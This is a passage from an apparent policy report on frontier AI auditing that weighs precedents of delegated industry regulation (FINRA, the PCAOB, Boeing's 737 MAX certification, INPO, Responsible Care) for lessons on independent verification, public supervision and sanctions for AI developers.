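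The shortage also weakens random assignment. If six organisations are qualified and each has ties to half of the developers, a developer would be assigned one of about three auditors. It could get to know each of them well, and an evaluator that lost one client's goodwill might lose a large part of its other income. *Frontier AI Auditing* therefore calls for rapid growth in the number of auditors and credible oversight of them. These aims conflict in the short run, because strict entry rules would shrink a pool that is already too small.

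The six signatories of the White House accord must each have an auditor by 31 December 2026, but California has until May 2027 to publish its criteria for licensed verifiers, and the first compulsory audits in Illinois are not due until 2028.

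## Results of delegated regulation in other industries

Many arrangements proposed for AI have precedents in older industries. Hassabis modelled his AI body on FINRA, the brokers' regulator, and Amodei compared his proposed agency to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which leaves much of its checking to aircraft makers. Auditors, nuclear operators and chemical companies have also regulated themselves, with very different degrees of public supervision.

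### Brokers and auditors

American law has let securities dealers police themselves under government supervision since 1938. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) took its present form in 2007, when the National Association of Securities Dealers absorbed the regulatory arm of the New York Stock Exchange. FINRA writes conduct rules for more than 3,000 brokerage firms, inspects them and punishes violations. The Securities and Exchange Commission, a federal agency, reviews FINRA's rules, can change them and hears appeals against its penalties. Most brokerage firms that deal with the public must belong to FINRA, so expulsion usually puts a firm out of business.

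The arrangement failed badly in the 1990s, when NASD also owned the Nasdaq stock market. Nasdaq dealers could quote prices in eighths of a dollar. In 1994 the economists William Christie and Paul Schultz reported that for 70 of 100 heavily traded stocks, dealers almost never used the odd eighths. This kept the gap between buying and selling prices at 25 cents or more, at investors' expense. The SEC concluded in 1996 that NASD had not policed its dealers properly. NASD had to separate its regulatory work from the market and agreed to spend another $100 million on enforcement. Outsiders could detect the problem because the quotes were on record, and a public agency had the power to force reform.

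Supervision has not made discipline in the financial advice industry especially strict. Mark Egan, Gregor Matvos and Amit Seru studied American financial advisers from 2005 to 2015 and found that 7 percent had a record of misconduct. Past offenders were five times as likely as the average adviser to commit new misconduct. Nobody knows how a purely public regulator would have done with the same advisers.

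The Constitution may also require the SEC's oversight of FINRA. In November 2024 a federal appeals court held that FINRA probably could not expel a firm before the SEC had reviewed the decision. If Congress gave a private AI body the power to shut a developer out of the market, that body would probably need a public agency to oversee it too.

Auditors had much less supervision until 2002. Their professional institute wrote the auditing standards, and the large firms reviewed one another's quality controls. Weeks after the energy company Enron went bankrupt in December 2001, its auditor, Arthur Andersen, announced that it had passed a review by its rival Deloitte. Andersen had earned $52 million from Enron in 2000, more than half of it for work other than auditing.

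The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 made the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) responsible for overseeing listed companies' auditors. The board is a private non-profit, but the SEC appoints its five members and approves its rules and budget. Only two members may be certified accountants. The board sets auditing standards, inspects the largest firms every year and can fine or ban auditors. Listed companies and brokers fund it through compulsory fees, so an audit firm can't punish it by withholding money.

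The best evidence that PCAOB inspections help comes from outside the United States. Foreign firms audit many companies listed on American exchanges, but some governments refused for years to admit the board's inspectors. Phillip Lamoreaux (2016) compared auditors the board could inspect with those it could not. The auditors open to inspection more often warned that a client might fail or that its financial controls were weak. The countries may have differed in other ways, but this comparison is more informative than comparing American audits before and after 2002, when the law also changed much else.

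An independent inspector can still lose its independence. A PCAOB employee who joined the audit firm KPMG in 2015 brought confidential information about which audits the board planned to inspect, and KPMG later obtained more from people still at the board. The firm used this information to revisit those audits before the inspectors arrived. In 2019, KPMG paid $50 million to settle charges over this and cheating in its internal exams. An AI developer would have the same advantage if it learned an evaluator's questions beforehand.

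### Boeing's authorised representatives

The FAA has relied on manufacturers' employees for some certification work for more than 50 years, because it has too few staff to check every part of every aircraft. Under a programme it created in 2005, Boeing employees called authorised representatives decided on the agency's behalf whether designs met its requirements. The FAA kept the power to write those requirements.

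The FAA delegated a growing share of the certification work on the 737 MAX to Boeing while the company developed the aircraft. In 2013 the FAA delegated 28 of 87 certification tasks, and by November 2016, four months before the FAA certified the design, Boeing had 79 of 91. These figures appear in *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), which the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure wrote after an 18-month investigation.

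The new aircraft had software called MCAS that pushed its nose down automatically in certain conditions. MCAS could act on a reading from a single sensor, and most pilots did not know it existed. False readings set it off on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both aircraft crashed, killing all 346 people on board.

Some authorised representatives knew about the danger. In 2012 a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS switched on unexpectedly, and judged the outcome "catastrophic". Federal guidelines assume that pilots respond within four seconds. Four representatives knew of this result, and the committee found no evidence that any of them told the FAA. The FAA did not hear about concerns that a representative raised inside Boeing in 2016 about faulty sensor data and repeated MCAS activation, both of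 which contributed to the crashes.

The representatives often had no duty to report such things, and they had reasons to keep quiet. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39 percent of the representatives who responded said they had experienced "undue pressure", and 29 percent worried about the consequences of reporting it.

The committee's report came from one party's staff, but a separate audit by the Department of Transportation's inspector general reached compatible conclusions. The audit found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established certification process, which means the aircraft could pass every required step with a fatal flaw in its design. It also found that the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash, and that the programme did not ensure that Boeing's representatives were adequately independent.

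The FAA had strong formal powers, since no airline can fly an aircraft that the agency refuses to certify, but it had used its lesser powers mildly. To settle 13 enforcement investigations in 2015, Boeing paid $12 million and accepted the risk of another $24 million in penalties. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure compares this with Boeing's gross profits of more than $80 billion over roughly the period of the violations. The initial payment was about 0.015 percent of those profits. The committee also found that FAA managers had overruled their technical experts in Boeing's favour, including on lightning protection for another aircraft.

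Congress then passed the bipartisan Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020, as the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Statements on DOT Inspector General's Second Report* (2021) notes. The Act requires manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information to the FAA, including details of systems that can act without a pilot's command. The FAA must approve the individuals who will act on its behalf, and it may delegate work on critical new design features only after reviewing them itself. Anyone who interferes with these individuals' work can face a penalty.

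The law put tighter limits on delegation but did not end it. In 2019 the FAA had already stopped letting Boeing issue the final safety certificates for individual 737 MAX aircraft, and it returned part of that authority in September 2025. In January 2024, a panel blew off a 737 MAX in flight because workers had not reinstalled the bolts that held it. That was a manufacturing fault, so it is weak evidence about whether the new rules on design approval work.

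Clark and Hadfield treat the 737 MAX crashes as showing the limits of mixing public and private regulation. However, from 2010 to 2018, American airlines flew more than ten million flights a year with one passenger death in total, while manufacturers did most of the certification work. Many things besides certification keep airlines safe, but these figures are evidence against the view that delegation is always dangerous. The FAA had intended delegation for familiar, low-risk designs, but let it extend to a new system that its own engineers had not understood.

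### Nuclear operators as one another's inspectors

The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in March 1979 convinced American nuclear companies that an accident at one plant could end the business for all of them. By the end of the year they had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). It sets standards of good practice and inspects each site about every two years, using teams that include staff from other companies' plants. The plant's managers receive a confidential report and a rating, and the chief executives learn how their plants compare with everyone else's.

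Even with INPO in place, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) kept its own rules, its inspectors, and its power to close a plant. King and Lenox report in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* that INPO twice disclosed its assessment of a plant to the NRC, which in one case ordered a shutdown. They cite Joseph Rees, a political scientist who wrote the main study of INPO, *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), and who called the NRC the "regulatory gorilla in the closet".

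Nuclear operators also have financial reasons to care about the least safe plants among them. They insure their plants through a mutual company that requires INPO membership and considers the institute's ratings when setting premiums. A federal law, the Price-Anderson Act, also requires every operator to contribute up to about $166 million per reactor if damage from an accident at one plant exceeds that plant's own liability insurance. A company with ten reactors could owe up to about $1.66 billion for an accident at another company's plant.

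The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) shut the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania in 1987 after learning that operators had slept on duty. The industry's Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) had criticised the plant for years, but the plant had not improved enough. After the shutdown, INPO told the owner's board of directors that the plant was an embarrassment to the industry, and the company's two top executives soon left. Peer pressure helped remove executives whom a public inspector would have struggled to remove, but only after the NRC had closed the plant.

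A typical American reactor had about seven unplanned automatic shutdowns in 1980 and fewer than one a year by the late 1990s. It is hard to tell how much INPO contributed to this improvement, because every operator joined, leaving no comparison group, and the NRC rewrote many of its own rules after Three Mile Island. Both bodies missed a serious danger at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, where acid had eaten a large hole in the reactor vessel's lid by the time workers found it in 2002.

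### What Responsible Care did for pollution

The chemical industry had a similar motive for self-regulation. A gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984 and damaged the whole industry's reputation. In the late 1980s the main American trade association, now the American Chemistry Council, launched Responsible Care and made it a condition of membership. Members promised to follow more than 100 management practices.

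The programme required companies to make an effort but did not specify results. Its pollution code called for "ongoing reduction" of waste, but each company chose how much to reduce and how. King and Lenox point out that a company could have met the requirement with a plan to save office paper. Members assessed their own progress, and nobody outside the industry had to check their assessments. The association could expel a company that persistently ignored the code, but it had never done so.

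To test whether the programme worked, King and Lenox compared members with other chemical companies from 1987 to 1996. Their data covered 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 firms, of which 130 were members in 1990 and 160 in 1996. They took each plant's releases from the federal reports that Bennear later used to study planning laws, and weighted each chemical by its danger:

E = Σ (pounds released × toxicity weight)

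The weight is one divided by the number of pounds that triggers an emergency response under federal law. Arsenic has a one-pound trigger and a weight of 1, while isopropyl alcohol has a 5,000-pound trigger and a weight of 1/5,000. A plant that released ten pounds of arsenic would score 10, and one that released 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol would score 1.

Big plants pollute more than small ones, and some products are dirtier to make than others. King and Lenox therefore estimated the typical pollution score for a plant's size and branch of the industry, and measured how far each plant was above or below it. They then tracked how each company's position changed from year to year.

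Members initially polluted more than comparable companies, and in the main analysis they improved more slowly. When King and Lenox controlled for permanent differences between companies, the gap was no longer statistically significant. This stricter test has limited statistical power because it relies on the few companies that joined or left during the period. The data therefore provide no evidence that membership made companies better, though they do not prove that it made them worse.

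Toxicity-weighted emissions from the whole industry fell by nearly half over the same decade. Non-members improved faster after 1990 than they had before, while members continued at roughly their earlier pace. Without this comparison, the association could have presented the industry-wide fall as its own success. Some members were unpersuaded by the findings. The Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) reported that Georgia-Pacific still considered the programme effective.

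Responsible Care may have helped the chemical industry's reputation more than it helped people living near chemical plants. *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* (Barnett and King) examines how an accident at one chemical company hurt the others. This harm grew after a major industry crisis and shrank after Responsible Care began. A company could therefore benefit from the programme even if members' emissions fell no faster than those of other companies.

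Economists who corrected for which companies chose to join estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16 percent between 1988 and 2001. The same researchers found that it reduced accidents by 0.7 to 3 a year per 100 plants, depending on the method. *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2014) suggests that companies may follow safety rules without outside pressure because safe plants are in their own interest. An explosion damages the company's equipment and injures its workers, whereas much of the harm from pollution falls on people outside the plant.

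Criticism led the association to add outside checks. It introduced peer reviews in 1996 and approved compulsory certification by independent auditors in 2002. Certification began in 2005. Members had to complete the first round by the end of 2007 and renew every three years.

This change should have been a good test of whether independent verification can make a weak scheme effective. Two studies compared members with non-members before and after 2005. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (2019) examined 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found no discernible average effect on emissions. An early draft had pointed to a reduction, which some accounts of the programme still repeat. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) examined 1,136 plants over the same years and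 found no significant effect on accidents.

A small benefit can exist without producing a statistically significant result, and both studies stop in 2010. But the lack of a measurable effect is straightforward to explain, because the auditors certified that a company had a management system, while the company still chose the system's targets.

The Responsible Care programme continues, and the American Chemistry Council's *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers* (2024) reports that nearly 1,200 member facilities undergo third-party audits. Since 2017, members have cut sulphur oxide emissions by 45 percent, but their emissions of hazardous air pollutants have risen by 2 percent and the number of facilities reporting those pollutants has risen by 14 percent. The association does not compare these figures with non-members' results, so, like the industry-wide decline in the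 1990s, they do not show whether the programme caused the changes.

### Which delegated step failed

| Case | What private bodies took on | Public supervision | Strongest sanction | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FINRA and NASD | Conduct rules, inspection and discipline | SEC reviews rules and penalties | Expulsion from the business | Dealers' conduct in the 1990s went unpunished until outsiders exposed it |
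| Auditors before 2002 | Standards and peer review | Light | Loss of reputation or licence | Andersen passed a review weeks after Enron failed |
| PCAOB | Standards, inspection and discipline | SEC appoints the board and approves rules | Ban on auditing listed companies | Better audits where it could inspect |
| Boeing | Most verification of its own design | FAA, which lacked key information | Refusal or withdrawal of certification | Two crashes of a certified aircraft |
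| INPO | Good-practice standards and peer inspection | NRC with its own rules and inspectors | Costlier insurance, referral to the NRC | Large improvement, cause uncertain |
| Responsible Care | Goals, practices and, until 2005, verification | None specific to the programme | Expulsion from a trade association, unused | No measurable gain in pollution |

Differences in verification may explain why some cases succeeded and others failed. NASD shared a market with the people it was checking, Andersen's reviewer shared a profession with them, and Boeing's representatives shared an employer. Delegated implementation can't explain the difference, because private firms ran the aircraft factories, reactors and chemical plants in the successful cases too.

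Independent verification alone was not enough, however. Responsible Care began using outside auditors in 2005, but this brought no detectable improvement because its members still set their own targets. In Boeing's case, the government set the safety requirements, but the company's own employees judged whether the design met them. Letting an interested party either set the goal or verify compliance was enough to weaken the process.

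Public supervision helped when the supervisor knew what was happening and was willing to act. The SEC made NASD reform, and the NRC gave INPO's criticism some force. The FAA had at least as much legal authority as either, but it did not know about the ten-second test, and its managers sometimes sided with Boeing. King and Lenox suggest that industry schemes may need explicit sanctions from "informed outsiders", and the Boeing case suggests that the outsiders' information matters as much as their powers.

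Expulsion deters misconduct only if membership is worth a great deal. A broker expelled from FINRA loses its business, whereas a chemical company expelled from its trade association could keep making chemicals. Nuclear operators shared insurance and liability, which gave each company a reason to pay for inspections of its competitors. *The prospects for industry self regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004) explains the problem these arrangements address. When the whole industry is harmed by one company's failure, each company is tempted to let the others make the effort.

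Andrew King, who co-wrote two of the chemical studies, identifies similar features in programmes that work. According to the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation*, these programmes draw on outside coercion from campaign groups or the threat of regulation, evaluate compliance impartially, and give members a forum for changing the rules. INPO fits this description well.

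### How far the comparison reaches AI

Frontier AI, like nuclear power, has few companies, and any one of them could damage the reputation of the rest. But American nuclear operators in the 1980s were mostly utilities with local monopolies, so they lost no customers by helping each other run reactors more safely. AI developers compete for the same customers, and sharing a safety technique may reveal how a model works.

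The harshest penalties are also difficult to use in a small industry. FINRA can expel one firm out of thousands without disturbing the market. Andersen's collapse in 2002 left four large audit firms, and when KPMG admitted in 2005 to selling illegal tax shelters, prosecutors settled for $456 million instead of seeking a conviction that might have left only three. A regulator overseeing about five frontier developers would hesitate for the same reason, particularly if the government relied on their models.

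The pace of change is a greater difficulty. INPO's inspectors return to much the same reactor every two years, and a Responsible Care certificate lasts for three, but an AI developer may replace its leading model several times in that period. Oversight can fall behind even in a slow-moving industry. The 737 MAX was a new version of a 1967 design, and the Department of Transportation OIG found that the FAA's guidance did not adequately cover new technology in an existing model. AI developers also release new versions under familiar names, and an evaluator could wrongly assume that little has changed.

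Measurement may be the weakest part of the analogy, since AI safety has no equivalent of stock quotes or toxic-release reports. King and Lenox warned that a study like theirs would be almost impossible in many other industries.

The chemical industry's record on accidents and pollution supports the earlier argument that developers most need outside pressure to adopt safeguards that don't pay for themselves. Misuse resembles pollution because it harms outsiders and leaves the developer with a model it can still sell. A nuclear accident also harms outsiders, but it destroys the operator's reactor too. Shared liability could give AI developers a stronger interest in one another's safeguards, but Ball's proposed protection from misuse lawsuits would reduce that interest.

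These cases are famous, which limits what they can show about how often delegated regulation fails. Suppose 100 industries delegate their safety checks and five suffer a notorious disaster. A researcher who studies those five and one celebrated success will find failure in five cases out of six, although the true rate is one in twenty. Nobody has a complete list of real delegated schemes from which to calculate the actual failure rate. Tallberg and colleagues found a similar bias in research on international organisations.

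The effects of reforms that follow a disaster are also hard to isolate. Safety records look worst just after a disaster, so some improvement is likely even without reform, and governments usually change several things at once. Studies with comparison groups therefore deserve more weight, especially those of Responsible Care and of foreign auditors, although these cover only one programme and one regulator.

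A single case can disprove a general rule. The 737 MAX crashes showed that a public goal and a powerful regulator are not always enough to make delegated checks safe. INPO's record in nuclear power suggests that an industry can sometimes inspect itself usefully. Neither case shows how likely a new AI body would be to succeed.
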